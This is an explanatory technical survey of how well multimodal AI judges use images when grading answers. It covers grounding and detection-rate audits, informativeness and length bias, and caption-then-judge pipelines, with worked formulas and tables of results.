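Suppose a judge reads 80 of 100 original charts correctly but only 50 of the edited ones, and re-encoding changes 5 verdicts. Its detection rate is 0.80 and its grounding score is 0.45. The formula gives 0.80 − 0.45 − 0.05 = 0.30, which matches the drop from 80 to 50 charts out of 100. Someone who saw only the grounding score would underestimate how well this judge reads the unedited images it will grade in practice.

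The most extreme case in the audit is Llama-3.2-Vision, an open model with 11 billion parameters, on the ScienceQA maps. It scored the correct answer higher for all 22 maps, a detection rate of 1.00. Its grounding score was 0.00 and re-encoding changed no verdicts, so the share of missed edits is 1.00 − 0.00 − 0.00 = 1.00. Taken at face value, these results mean that the judge used the content of every original map but detected none of the edits.

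Khanbayov and Kurban describe the result as the rate at which a judge reads the original image correctly but fails on the edited one. Strictly, it is a net figure. If a judge correctly reads 10 edited charts after misreading their originals, those 10 offset 10 edits that it missed. The true share of missed edits can therefore be higher than the formula gives, but not lower.

The derivation also assumes that a misreading never matches the false statement. This assumption fails for yes/no questions, where the only possible misreading is the false answer. A judge that misreads the original image accepts the false answer. If it then reads the edited image correctly, it accepts the same answer again, and its unchanged verdict looks like a missed edit. HallusionBench and MathVista have this problem, so the formula strictly applies only to ChartQA and ScienceQA.

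### The audit of nine judges

Khanbayov and Kurban tested nine judges on 100 items from ChartQA, 104 from HallusionBench, 16 from MathVista and 22 from ScienceQA. Human reviewers checked 50 edits from each of the two larger datasets and found all of them valid. The table shows each judge's average over the four datasets.

| Judge | Grounding score | Detection rate | Missed edits |
|---|---|---|---|
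| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.14 |
| VisualPRM-8B | 0.57 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.13 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.46 | 0.65 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.13 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| InternVL3-8B | 0.21 | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | −0.01 | 0.48 | 0.46 |

VisualPRM is a reward model trained to score individual reasoning steps, and the other eight are general models. Gemini-3.5-Flash, the newest judge in the audit, has the highest grounding score. A perfect 1.00 on the 22 maps raises its average, but it also scored highest on ChartQA (0.61) and HallusionBench (0.55).

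Across the 36 combinations of nine judges and four datasets, the grounding score was lower than the detection rate in 32 and equal to it in three. The exception was Qwen2.5-VL on MathVista, which had a grounding score of 0.44 and a detection rate of 0.38 on only 16 items. On the two larger datasets, the detection rate was higher in all 18 combinations, by 0.32 on average. The formula predicts this pattern as long as edited images are no easier to read than the originals.

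The researchers had seen this pattern before they derived the formula, so it could not count as a successful prediction. They wrote down a prediction of the same pattern for a tenth model, Qwen3-VL-8B, before testing it, and the prediction held on all four datasets. On ChartQA, for example, the model's grounding score was 0.04 and its detection rate was 0.21.

For the two larger datasets, Khanbayov and Kurban also divide $\pi_2$ by $\pi_1$ to estimate the share of readable edits that a judge acts on. The median ratio is 0.54. Half of the ratios come from HallusionBench's yes/no questions, where the formula does not strictly apply. The published figures for ChartQA alone give a median of 0.60, so the estimate doesn't depend much on the yes/no questions.

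### Why the edits go unnoticed

A judge may miss an edit because it is too small to notice, even if the judge weighs text properly. Khanbayov and Kurban tested this explanation on ChartQA by changing bars by different amounts in 511 edited charts. They expected the verdicts of four open judges to follow larger changes more often, but three judges showed no such trend. The fourth, Llama-3.2-Vision, showed a statistically significant trend, but the rate at which its verdicts followed the edits varied by only 0.027 between the most and least effective sizes. The researchers report this as a null result, so the audit measures how many edits fail to change the verdict but does not explain why.

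Alternatively, the model may register the edit but give something else more weight. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues, 2026) studied this in ten open models with 493 pictures of recolored objects, such as a blue banana. When a model wrongly called the banana yellow, a simple classifier could still recover the true color from the model's early layers, almost as accurately as when the model answered correctly. The strength of this internal signal correlated only weakly with the model's answer (0.20). The margin by which the score for "blue" exceeded the score for "yellow" in the last layer predicted the answer much better (0.85).

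They then replaced each model's internal state with one produced by a picture of an ordinary yellow banana. This switched between 60% and 84% of answers from the color shown to the usual color, and in most of the models nearly all of the effect came from the image tokens. Information from the image therefore affected the output but did not always determine it.

These models were answering questions rather than grading. This explanation may also fit the missed chart edits less well, because most people and models have a prior that bananas are yellow but none about the height of a bar in an unfamiliar chart.

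*Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), which trains a judge on injected visual errors, describes both kinds of failure. Some judges misread the image, while others read it correctly when asked directly but follow a plausible answer when grading, as in the example of the park's name. The grounding score is equally low in both cases, but asking the judge what the edited image shows is a simple way to tell them apart.

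### How many false alarms?

Khanbayov and Kurban count a false alarm when a judge's grounding score is below 0.20, which suggests that it ignores the image, but its detection rate is above 0.50, which shows otherwise. A judge that can't see the image can only guess which of the two answers is correct, so it should exceed 0.50 only by luck. Khanbayov and Kurban found six false alarms among the 36 combinations.

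| Judge and dataset | Items | Grounding score | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-Vision, ScienceQA | 22 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, HallusionBench | 104 | 0.19 | 0.71 |
| InternVL3, HallusionBench | 104 | 0.15 | 0.58 |
| LLaVA-OneVision, HallusionBench | 104 | 0.15 | 0.56 |
| InternVL3, MathVista | 16 | 0.06 | 0.56 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision, ChartQA | 100 | −0.05 | 0.51 |

The last four are weak. Someone guessing on 104 pairs would score between 0.40 and 0.60 about 95% of the time, and on 16 pairs the range is wider. A detection rate of 0.51 on 100 charts is no evidence that Llama-3.2-Vision read them.

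The limit of 0.50 also assumes that the text gives no clue about which answer is false, which is hard to guarantee. In the first version of the map test, judges without the image detected nearly every false answer. The answer named the highlighted state, so a judge that knew its capital didn't need the map. Removing the name from the answer and the question did not help, because the false capital was rarely among the question's four options, so a judge could still rule it out. Fixing this reduced the dataset from 48 items to 22.

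After the fix, the five open judges had detection rates between 0.36 and 0.64 without seeing the maps. With so few items, lucky guessing could produce a rate of 0.64, but the text may also still contain clues. If 0.64 is the limit, only the first two false alarms remain. The researchers did not run this text-only check on Claude, so its limit on HallusionBench is unknown. The highest rate for an open judge on that dataset was 0.60.

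### The trouble with the clearest case

Llama-3.2-Vision could not have ranked all 22 pairs correctly by guessing, so it must have used the maps. Its grounding score of zero may not mean that it missed the edits, because the researchers used a cutoff to convert its numerical scores to accept or reject. On these maps, the average score fell from 8.2 to 6.5 after the edit, but individual scores rarely crossed the cutoff, so the conversion discarded most of the judge's response to the image. Blank and mismatched images did not change any of its verdicts on the maps.

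As a direct check, Khanbayov and Kurban asked the open judges to report what each image showed, which should give the same $\pi_1$ as the detection rate. For Llama-3.2-Vision on the maps, the result differed from the detection rate by 0.86. Since the detection rate was 1.00, the judge can have reported the right value for only about 3 of the 22 maps. They attribute the difference to the cutoff, but detection compares the scores themselves. Perhaps the model can tell which of two capitals fits a map better without being able to name the state. In that case, the formula is wrong to treat detecting an error and reading the image as the same ability.

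A low grounding score does not prove that a judge ignores the image, because the judge may have missed the edit or the cutoff may be badly placed. Anyone using the test should report the detection rate with and without the image alongside the grounding score. If the judge gives numerical scores, they should also report how far those scores moved.

In the direct check, scores also depended on wording. On MathVista, three of the four open judges gave about 7 to 9 points out of 10 to correct answers ending in "yes", but only about 3 to 5 to correct answers ending in "no".

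### From test scores to choosing answers

The injected errors are artificial. Each false answer contains a single wrong statement in otherwise correct text, while a real model's mistakes may come in groups and change the rest of the answer. The images are also limited. Khanbayov and Kurban tried to include everyday photographs from a fifth dataset, GQA, by recoloring objects, but dropped the dataset because reviewers found only 70% of the edits valid after seven rounds of improvements, below the required 95%. Some of the new colors were too hard to see, and some scenes contained a second object like the edited one.

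Developers often use a judge to pick the best of several answers, so a useful test should predict which judges do this well. Khanbayov and Kurban had eight of the judges choose among a correct answer and several wrong ones. On ChartQA, the wrong answers included bar values up to 50% too high or too low. The main text reports error rates from 11% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 71% for Llama-3.2-Vision, but an appendix table lists 8% and 55% for the same two judges.

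Neither test predicted these errors. On ChartQA, the rank correlation between the grounding score and the error rate was zero. Judges with higher detection rates tended to make more errors on ChartQA (a correlation of 0.60) but fewer on ScienceQA (−0.66), though neither correlation was statistically significant with eight judges. Claude had the lowest detection rate on ChartQA, at 0.21, but was the best at selecting answers. A developer who needs a judge to select answers should therefore test it on that task.

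### Blank images against wrong images

The audit also included ablations that replaced the original image with either a blank image or one from another item. The four proprietary judges changed their verdicts on 77% of items with the blank image, but on only 57% with the mismatched one. The four general open judges changed their verdicts more often with the mismatched image (41%) than with the blank one (24%). Khanbayov and Kurban conclude that a judge that reacts strongly to a missing image and weakly to a wrong one is responding to the presence of an image rather than its content.

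This describes some of the proprietary judges better than others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 90% of its verdicts for blank images and 33% for mismatched ones. GPT-4o, averaged the same way, changed about 60% for blank images and 67% for mismatched ones, which is closer to the open judges' pattern.

Lee and colleagues found the reverse for two of the same models. Gemini-2.5-Flash lowered its scores by 42% of the possible amount for a black image and 76% for an unrelated one. Claude Sonnet 4.5, without reasoning, lowered them by 45% and 86%. The unrelated image had the larger effect in 29 of their 30 sets of results.

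The choice of wrong image may explain the disagreement. Lee and colleagues used random images, which are obvious mismatches. Khanbayov and Kurban took theirs from other items in the audit. When one map replaces another, for example, the judge has to detect that a different state is highlighted. The studies also measured different things, since one counted changed verdicts in either direction and the other measured how far scores fell. A tester could use random images to see whether the judge detects an obvious mismatch, and similar ones to see whether it checks the details.

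### Are judges nearly blind?

Zou and colleagues called judges nearly blind because their image reliance scores were so low. But GPT-4o had a grounding score of 0.95 on the maps in the audit, so its verdict followed almost every edit. "Nearly blind" is therefore wrong as a general description of GPT-4o.

Khanbayov and Kurban object that removing an image mixes a judge's reaction to the missing image with its use of the image's content. This is a fair criticism of counting changed verdicts, but it doesn't explain the small scores that Zou and colleagues found. If a missing image disrupted a judge's grading, its accuracy without the image would fall, and the judge would appear to rely on images more than it does.

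The better explanation is that the two studies gave judges different kinds of answers to compare. Zou and colleagues used answers from different models, which differed in detail, length and style as well as accuracy, so a judge could often tell from the text which one people preferred. In the audit, the two answers were nearly identical except for one statement about the image, so a judge had little else on which to base a verdict. A judge can use the image when the texts are evenly matched and still rely on the text when one answer looks better.

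The results of Zou and colleagues also show a sign of this. Without the image, the judges favored the more informative answer even more strongly than with it. The image counteracted the text's influence, but too weakly to overcome it.

Neither study varied the text and the content of the image together to measure how much of one it takes to outweigh the other. Cai and colleagues came closer with 70 easy questions, which the judges answered correctly 93% of the time when asked directly. When the judges graded deliberately wrong answers to the same questions, they rejected 84% when the answer stood alone and 77% when a persuasive explanation came with it. GPT-5.4 mini answered 98.5% of the questions correctly, but adding the explanation still lowered its rejection rate by 7 points.

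## Measuring how much detail, length and fluent wording sway the judge

When two models answer the same question, their answers usually differ in length, detail and style as well as accuracy, so the judge's verdict alone does not show which difference decided it. A tester can sort existing pairs by one feature of the text and compare the judge's accuracy between the groups, or rewrite the answers so that only that feature changes. Sorting keeps the answers realistic but cannot fully separate features that tend to occur together, such as length and detail. Rewriting separates them but produces artificial text.

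### Sorting pairs by detail

Zou and colleagues sorted the pairs in their two benchmarks by informativeness, meaning how much an answer adds to a minimal reply, such as explanations, context or examples. In one group, people had preferred the more informative answer. In the other, they had preferred the less informative one. The informativeness bias is the judge's accuracy on the first group minus its accuracy on the second:

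$$\text{IB} = \text{Acc}_{\text{more}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{less}}$$

A judge that agreed with people on every pair would have a bias of 0. A judge that always chose the more informative answer would be right on every pair in the first group and wrong on every pair in the second, which gives a bias of 100 points. Length bias is calculated the same way, by comparing pairs in which people preferred the longer answer with pairs in which they preferred the shorter one.

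These are the results on MLLM-as-a-Judge, with accuracies in percent and biases in percentage points:

| Judge | Accuracy when the more detailed answer is better | Accuracy when the less detailed answer is better | Informativeness bias | Length bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.3 | 26.3 | 59.0 | 32.9 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | 82.2 | 29.3 | 52.9 | 26.7 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 80.4 | 33.3 | 47.1 | 25.8 |
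| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 79.9 | 39.3 | 40.6 | 9.9 |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 68.6 | 39.1 | 29.5 | 19.3 |

All five judges agreed with people less than half the time on pairs where people rejected the more detailed answer. GPT-4o picked the more detailed answer in 73.7% of these pairs and in 85.3% of the pairs where people preferred it, a difference of only about 12 points. The biases on VL-RewardBench were similar, at 58.6 points for GPT-4o and 31.6 for Gemini-2.5-Flash. Removing the image increased the bias by up to 18.6 points.

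### How the mix of pairs hides the bias

GPT-4o still agreed with people on about 66% of all pairs, because the second group makes up only 32% of the benchmark. If $m$ is the share of pairs in which the less detailed answer is better, GPT-4o's overall accuracy in percent is

$$\text{Acc} = 85.3\,(1-m) + 26.3\,m = 85.3 - 59.0\,m$$

With $m = 0.32$, this gives 66.4%, and with equal groups it gives 55.8%. Once misleading pairs exceed about 60% of the data, GPT-4o does worse than chance. The informativeness bias is the slope of this line, so each additional 10 percentage points of misleading pairs lowers GPT-4o's accuracy by about 6 points.

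The mix can also change which judge looks best. GPT-4o leads LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B, a much smaller open model, by about a point on the original benchmark but trails it by about a point with equal groups.

Zou and colleagues argue that the balanced mix better shows the judges' real performance, but equal groups are no more natural than the original mix. The relevant mix is the one in the answers a developer plans to grade, and it can change during a project. For example, a policy that learns to add unsupported details will produce more pairs in which the more detailed answer is the worse one. A developer who has measured both accuracies can use the formula to estimate the effect of such a change, as long as the new pairs are about as difficult as the old ones.

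### A small bias does not make a good judge

Phi-4-multimodal, an open model from Microsoft, is the exception in the table, with a bias below 30 points on both benchmarks. But when the more detailed answer was worse, Phi-4 still chose it 60.9% of the time, about as often as Gemini-2.5-Flash (60.7%). Phi-4's bias is smaller only because it chose the more detailed answer less often when that answer was better, and a judge that chose at random would have no informativeness bias.

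Adding the two accuracies and subtracting 100 shows how much a judge's choice depends on which answer people preferred. The result is 19.2 points for Gemini and 11.6 for GPT-4o, but only 7.7 for Phi-4. Reports should therefore always give the bias alongside the two accuracies used to calculate it.

### What counts as more informative

Comparing the lengths of answers only requires counting words, but deciding which answer is more informative requires judgment. Zou and colleagues had GPT-4o make that choice without seeing the images. It had to consider helpfulness, relevance, depth and level of detail, and was instructed to ignore correctness and not to declare ties.

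To check the labels, human annotators judged 100 pairs from each benchmark by the same criteria, also without the images. They agreed with GPT-4o on 91% of the pairs from MLLM-as-a-Judge and 94% of those from VL-RewardBench. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.82 and 0.88 respectively.

The remaining disagreements matter more than they seem to because the second group is small. If GPT-4o mislabeled a random 9% of the pairs in MLLM-as-a-Judge, about a fifth of the second group would belong in the first. Random mistakes like these would make the bias look smaller because they mix the two groups.

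When GPT-4o is also the judge, however, its labeling mistakes may not be random. Polished wording could sway both its labels and its judgments, which would make its bias look larger. This overlap can't explain most of the result, because LLaVA-1.6-34B had an even larger bias of 60.2 points under GPT-4o's labels.

The labels also cover more than detail. The prompt asked whether each answer was relevant, complete and free of unnecessary digressions, and the last criterion counts against extra detail. In effect, GPT-4o chose the answer that would look better to a reader who couldn't see the image. The informativeness bias therefore measures the combined influence of everything that makes an answer look good without the image. Detail is probably a large part of this, but sorting the pairs cannot show how large.

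### Separating length from detail

More informative answers tend to be longer, so part of the informativeness bias could be a preference for length. To test this, Zou and colleagues had GPT-4o lengthen the shorter answer in each pair with repetition or padding that added no information. They kept only the pairs whose answers then differed by no more than five words, and measured the bias again.

| Judge | MLLM-as-a-Judge, original lengths | Equal lengths | VL-RewardBench, original lengths | Equal lengths |
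|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0 | 44.6 | 58.6 | 45.5 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 40.6 | 33.7 | 31.6 | 26.0 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | 52.9 | 40.2 | 55.4 | 39.1 |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 60.2 | 36.7 | 60.6 | 42.3 |

Equalizing the lengths removed between 17% and 39% of the bias, so most of it does not depend on length. One weakness of the test is that a judge might reject the padded answer for its repetition, which would look like a preference for information.

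Lee and colleagues tested how judges react to padding. They lengthened 200 answers by hand, adding filler sentences that left the meaning unchanged. Five judges then compared each original with its padded version, once in each order to cancel out any bias toward the first answer. Each judge's score is how often it preferred the original, so a judge unaffected by padding would score about 50%, and one that favored concise writing would score higher.

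Some judges strongly favored the padded answers. Lee and colleagues also tested whether the judges kept the same preference when two different answers swapped places, and found that padding swayed the judges more than order did.

These results make the equal-length test more convincing. If padding tends to help an answer, lengthening the less informative answers should have made them more attractive, but the judges still preferred the informative ones.

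The same results count against another of Zou and colleagues' conclusions, that informativeness bias is the root cause of length bias. If judges favored longer answers only because those answers usually contain more information, filler should not have helped. Length seems to have a smaller effect of its own, at least for some judges.

Telling the judge to disregard length doesn't eliminate its length bias. Zou and colleagues include this instruction in the prompt for BIRCH, their method for repairing judges, and GPT-4o still had a length bias of 20.3 points with that prompt.

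Judges may also respond to writing style. Lee and colleagues found that judges tended to score their own answers higher than those of other models. Higher average scores could also mean that the judge's answers were better, so a tester should check whether other judges rate them as highly.

### Fluent answers with a visual mistake

A false detail can still persuade the judge. One pair of answers in VL-RewardBench describes a picture of a black cat lying on a black laptop. The answer that people preferred mentions the cat's white fur and the open screen. The other is livelier but says the laptop is silver. Phi-4-multimodal chose the second answer and criticized the first for leaving out the silver color. Yet when Zou and colleagues had the model describe the picture, it correctly wrote that the laptop was black.

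*Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* tests such mistakes while keeping the other answer features nearly constant. The researchers started with correct answers and made two altered copies of each. In the first, they changed a visual detail, such as an object's color, the number of objects or their positions, but kept the reasoning fluent and plausible. In the second, they also damaged the reasoning.

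They tested two open judges with 7 billion parameters each, the general model Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Flex-Judge-VL-7B, which its developers trained for judging. When the copy contained both kinds of error, each judge distinguished it from the correct answer more than 80% of the time. When the copy contained only the visual error, accuracy fell to 69.5% for Qwen2.5-VL and 76.6% for Flex-Judge. The Qwen2.5-VL result is close to the 63% detection rate Khanbayov and Kurban found for the same model on charts, maps and other images.

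Many wrong answers in ordinary benchmarks probably contain bad reasoning as well as visual errors. A judge can reject these answers for their reasoning without checking the image, so its accuracy on them overstates how well it would catch a well-written answer with a single false detail.

The two versions had almost the same length and amount of detail, so neither feature explains these errors. The judges failed to penalize a false statement that fit the rest of the answer. The researchers count an error whenever the altered answer scores at least as high as the correct one, so some of the failures may have been ties, in which the judge missed the mistake but did not prefer the wrong answer.

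### Misreading the image or following the answer

The researchers asked each judge a direct question about the image to check whether it had read the image correctly. When a judge failed to penalize an altered answer, they attributed the error to misreading if it also answered the question wrongly, and to following the text if it answered correctly.

For Qwen2.5-VL, misreading accounted for errors on 14.0% of all pairs and following the answer for 16.4%. For Flex-Judge, the figures were 9.4% and 14.1%. The slides for *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* present following the answer as the more significant problem. The difference is clear for Flex-Judge but small for Qwen2.5-VL. A judge that misreads the image can also answer the direct question correctly through a lucky guess or a language prior, and its error is then counted as following the answer.

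The totals also depend on how often a judge reads the image correctly. Suppose Qwen2.5-VL had answered the direct question correctly for 800 of 1,000 pairs, an invented number. It would then have made 164 errors on those 800 pairs, or about 21%, and 140 errors on the other 200, or 70%. Misreading would account for fewer errors in total, but the judge would err much more often when it misread the image. Better vision would then prevent many errors, even though following the answer is the larger category.

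Misreadings of the image can favor either answer, so some cancel out over many training pairs. But a judge that relies on the answer's text over the image consistently rewards convincing but false details. The two problems can combine, because a judge that can't make out the image may rely on the text instead.

### Is the problem perception or arbitration?

Research on models that answer questions has produced a similar debate. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues tested models with recolored objects and showed that a model can register a color and still name another. They call the step in which a model resolves such a conflict "arbitration" and argue that models fail at this step.

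They then tried to correct the answers without retraining. One method took the average difference between a model's internal states for recolored and ordinary objects and added it to the model's early layers while it answered. A second method changed selected features within those layers. For each of three models, the better of the two methods raised accuracy by 2.0 to 3.8 points, from starting levels between 84% and 88%, which corrected between about a seventh and three tenths of the mistakes. The models evidently had some visual information that they were not using.

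Larger InternVL2 and Qwen2-VL models handled the conflict better. In the last layer of InternVL2, the visible color scored higher than the usual one for 58% of pictures at 8 billion parameters and 87% at 26 billion. For Qwen2-VL, the share rose from 75% at 7 billion to 96% at 72 billion. For LLaVA-1.5, it was 91% at both sizes tested. Arbitration can therefore get stronger as models improve.

The evidence for arbitration has two main limits. Even if a classifier can extract a color from a model's internal states, the rest of the model may not be able to use it. Recolored objects are also easy to see, so the results are weaker evidence about small labels or crowded scenes, where perception is more likely to fail.

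*Seeing is not Enough* (2026) also finds that the problem arises after perception. All four models studied had the visual evidence available but failed to connect it to their decision.

Other recent work finds that perception itself remains weak. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 current models on 544 tasks that are easy for people, such as counting the coffee mugs that have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged only 86% when they had to be right on every repeated attempt and every close variant of a task. Visual perception tasks accounted for 73% of all wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less on these than on text. *HumanSightBench* (2026), which contains 2,876 questions in seven categories of visual perception, also found consistent weaknesses on tasks people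 find easy.

Kelly and colleagues chose the original tasks because at least one of five models had failed them, and the 73% depends on how many visual tasks they included, so it doesn't estimate how often models misread ordinary images. A wrong answer to a visual task can also come from poor arbitration between what is seen and what is expected. For example, someone who expects every mug of coffee to steam might see that one doesn't and still miscount.

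The two sets of results are compatible because they involve different kinds of visual information. Arbitration is the more likely explanation when the detail is obvious and the text or prior knowledge contradicts it, while perception is more likely when a judge has to count, track small features or compare many objects. A tester can check a particular judge by asking it directly about the disputed detail several times. If its answers are wrong or inconsistent, it probably needs better vision or a clearer image. If they are consistently right, the problem is in how it grades.

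### Certain and hedged wording

An answer can also persuade by sounding certain. In one pair from VL-RewardBench, the question is how many flags are visible. One answer is that there are too many to count, and the other is 27, although the photograph clearly shows far more. The original annotators preferred the second answer, evidently because they found the exact number more convincing. Zou and colleagues later corrected the label.

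Sorting pairs by informativeness can't isolate this effect. The answer with the number is both more certain and more informative, and so is the answer with the invented park name. A judge that chose either one might be responding to its certainty, its detail or its apparent usefulness.

A direct test would change only the wording of a claim. For example, if the laptop in an image is not silver, a tester could write "the laptop is silver" and "the laptop appears to be silver", then write the same two sentences with the true color. The judge would score all four sentences with the same image. The difference in score between the certain and hedged versions of each claim would show how much the wording matters.

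Confident wording should not always count against an answer. When the image clearly shows a black laptop, "appears to be black" is needlessly cautious, and a judge could reasonably prefer the direct statement. The hedged version is better when the claim is false or the image is unclear. A judge that uses the image should change its preference accordingly, while one that always rewards confident wording would favor the direct statement in every case.

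### When the rubric asks for detail

A judge that prefers detail may be following its instructions, since the common rubric includes depth and level of detail among its criteria. The preference is also often right. In one pair, the question is what the red street signs in a picture mean. Both answers correctly explain that vehicles may not enter, and people preferred the one that also describes where the signs stand and what they are for. A judge that penalized all extra detail would get this pair wrong.

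However, the people who labeled the pairs used the same rubric and still preferred the less informative answer 32% of the time. GPT-4o agreed with them on only about a quarter of those pairs. Either people gave accuracy more weight than GPT-4o did, or they noticed more of the errors.

Some of those pairs involve no visual error. Zou and colleagues call the group correctness-driven, on the assumption that the more informative answer lost because it was wrong. In one of their examples, the question is what fills the balloon a boy is holding, and the preferred answer is that it contains a light gas. The other answer is more informative but never states what is inside, so a judge could reject it by rereading the question, without looking at the image. In other pairs, both answers may be accurate, and people may just have liked the shorter one. To measure how often detail outweighs visual evidence,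 a tester should separate out the pairs in which the more detailed answer makes a false statement about the image.

Human preferences can contain the same bias. Zou and colleagues treat people as unbiased by definition, but some of the labels they corrected suggest that people also favor longer answers. One question asks which way to push a red car to bring it closer to an American flag. Both answers are "left", but the annotators preferred the longer one, which explains that the flag is to the right of the car and then concludes that the car should go left. If similar errors remain in the labels, some pairs wrongly count as cases where the judge was right to prefer the more detailed answer, and the measured bias is too small.

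The rubric also can't be the only cause, because when Cai and colleagues asked judges only whether an answer was correct, plausible explanations still led the judges to accept more wrong answers. The answers altered to include a single visual mistake also suggest another cause, because judges missed many of the errors even though the correct versions were just as detailed.

A developer can measure the rubric's effect by grading the same pairs twice, once with the usual list of criteria and once with accuracy as a requirement and detail only as a tiebreaker. If the judge stops choosing answers with false details, the original rubric was largely responsible. If it still chooses them, the developer may need to tell it what to check. In *Seeing is not Enough*, how much written guidance helped depended on how well it fit the decision at hand, not on how much it contained. An instruction to check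 the color of the laptop may therefore help more than a longer, general reminder to look at the image.

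## Giving the judge a caption instead of the image

If a judge makes little use of images, a developer can put the visual information into words, which language models handle well. In a caption-then-judge pipeline, one model describes the image and another grades the answers from the description. The judge can be a language model with no vision, but its only information about the image comes from the caption.

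### How the pipeline works

1. A vision-language model receives the image with an instruction such as "Describe this image in detail" and writes a caption. It usually sees neither the question nor the answers.
2. A language model receives the question, the caption and the answers, and returns a score or a preference.

One reason to give the judge a caption is that a 300-word caption takes a few hundred tokens, while an image can take thousands. The captioner still has to process the image once, so the saving comes from reusing the caption to grade many answers.

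Text-only judges can also be very accurate when they have the right information. *VisionThink* (2025), which presents a method for training vision-language models, gave a language model the known correct answer and asked only whether a new answer matched it. The paper reports that language models were better judges than vision-language models and hallucinated less, and that a check of 1,000 cases found no mistakes. A caption, however, may not contain the correct answer.

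A third reason is that people can read and correct a caption, although few teams have the staff to do this for every image. For *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, one author reviewed 300 captions. With duplicate images included, this covered 1,063 of the 14,589 model-written captions, or about 7%.

When comparing results, it matters whether the caption replaces the image or is added to it. A judge that receives only the caption can't recover details the captioner left out, but one that also receives the image can still check it for them. A reference answer written by a person addresses the question directly, so it is more likely than a general caption to contain the detail that decides the grade.

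### The first text-only graders

Developers first graded this way mainly because GPT-4's public API accepted only text in 2023. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), which introduced the open model LLaVA, used 30 photographs from COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes with human-written captions. LLaVA answered 90 questions from the photographs, while GPT-4 answered them from the captions and the listed positions of objects. GPT-4 then read the same captions and positions and rated both sets of answers from 1 to 10. LLaVA's ratings came to 85.1% of those for GPT-4's own answers. If LLaVA correctly reported something that the descriptions lacked, the judge could not confirm it.

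For a harder set of 24 images, the researchers wrote long descriptions by hand, but even these had gaps. One describes a refrigerator with three yogurts, one of unknown flavor. When asked whether the refrigerator contained strawberry yogurt, LLaVA answered yes. The researchers count this as an error because the refrigerator held yogurt and strawberries separately, but a judge with only the description could not rule out that the yogurt of unknown flavor was strawberry.

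In *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) gave their reward model five human-written captions along with each COCO image, because it sometimes failed to detect invented details. On MMHal-Bench, a hallucination test of 96 questions, a policy trained with the ordinary reward model scored 1.8, no better than before this training. A policy trained with the new version scored 2.1. The new version also penalized long answers and wrong choices on questions with known answers, so the captions may not explain the whole gain.

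To grade responses to MMHal-Bench, Sun and colleagues gave text-only GPT-4 a human-written answer to each question and the names of the object categories in the image. When tested on two models' responses, GPT-4 agreed with people 94% of the time about whether a response contained a hallucination.

A reference answer can still be too short for a judge to check a detailed response against it. In one of the paper's examples, the human answer, based on a welcome sign, is that a photograph was taken at an airport in Houston. The trained policy's answer names George Bush Intercontinental Airport, places the scene in the baggage claim area and mentions suitcases. The human answer doesn't show whether any of these additions are correct.

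### Captions in the first judge benchmark

In 2024, Chen and colleagues tested judges without the image on about a tenth of the MLLM-as-a-Judge benchmark. The judges graded 612 single answers and 425 pairs, with either a detailed description of the image by GPT-4V or no visual information. The table shows how well the judges' scores correlated with human scores, and how often their choices between paired answers matched human choices, excluding ties.

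| Judge | Correlation, no image | Correlation, description | Pairs, no image | Pairs, description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 0.299 | 0.435 | 86.8% | 87.8% |
| Gemini | 0.108 | 0.120 | 75.8% | 78.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.223 | 0.154 | 64.4% | 59.1% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 0.151 | 0.054 | 73.1% | 54.3% |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 0.126 | 0.060 | 53.7% | 55.0% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that descriptions significantly improve text-only judging. This is true of GPT-4V's scores, but the correlations fell for all three models that could not process images, the ones captions are supposed to help. The smaller falls could be due to chance in a sample of this size. Mixtral's drop of 19 points on pairs is less likely to be, and may mean that the long description distracted an older model from the answers.

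They also note that judges with descriptions beat the usual result with images on pairs without ties. GPT-4V scored 87.8% with descriptions, compared with 77.3% with images on the full benchmark. But it scored 86.8% on the smaller sample with no visual information, so the descriptions can't explain most of the difference. The 87.8% and 86.8% scores may also cover different pairs, because GPT-4V returned verdicts on all 425 pairs with descriptions but on only 355 without them.

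### What the caption leaves out or gets wrong

A captioner that hasn't seen the answers has to guess which details will matter. Suppose a photograph shows a man in a green apron behind a market stall piled with lemons, with no prices on display. The caption is "A man in an apron stands behind a stall piled with oranges."

One question is how much the fruit costs. Answer A is that no price is visible, and answer B is that a handwritten card gives the price as two euros a kilo. The caption doesn't mention a card, so the judge can't tell whether the photograph has no card or the captioner left it out. If the judge treats every unmentioned detail as false, it correctly rejects B, but it would also reject a true statement that the apron is green. If it accepts that unmentioned details could be true, it may choose B, which looks more helpful.

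Another question is which fruit the man is selling. The correct answer is lemons, but the caption identifies the fruit as oranges, so a judge that follows the caption picks the wrong answer. This is a particular risk when the same model writes the captions and the answers, because it may misread the image the same way both times.

A simple formula shows how these errors limit the judge. Take pairs in which one answer is true, the other is false, and they differ in a single detail. Let $r$ be the share of pairs for which the caption gives that detail correctly, and $m$ the share for which it leaves the detail out. In the remaining pairs, the caption supports the false answer. If the judge always follows the caption when it can, and is right with probability $g$ when the detail is missing, its accuracy is

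$$\text{Acc} = r + g\,m$$

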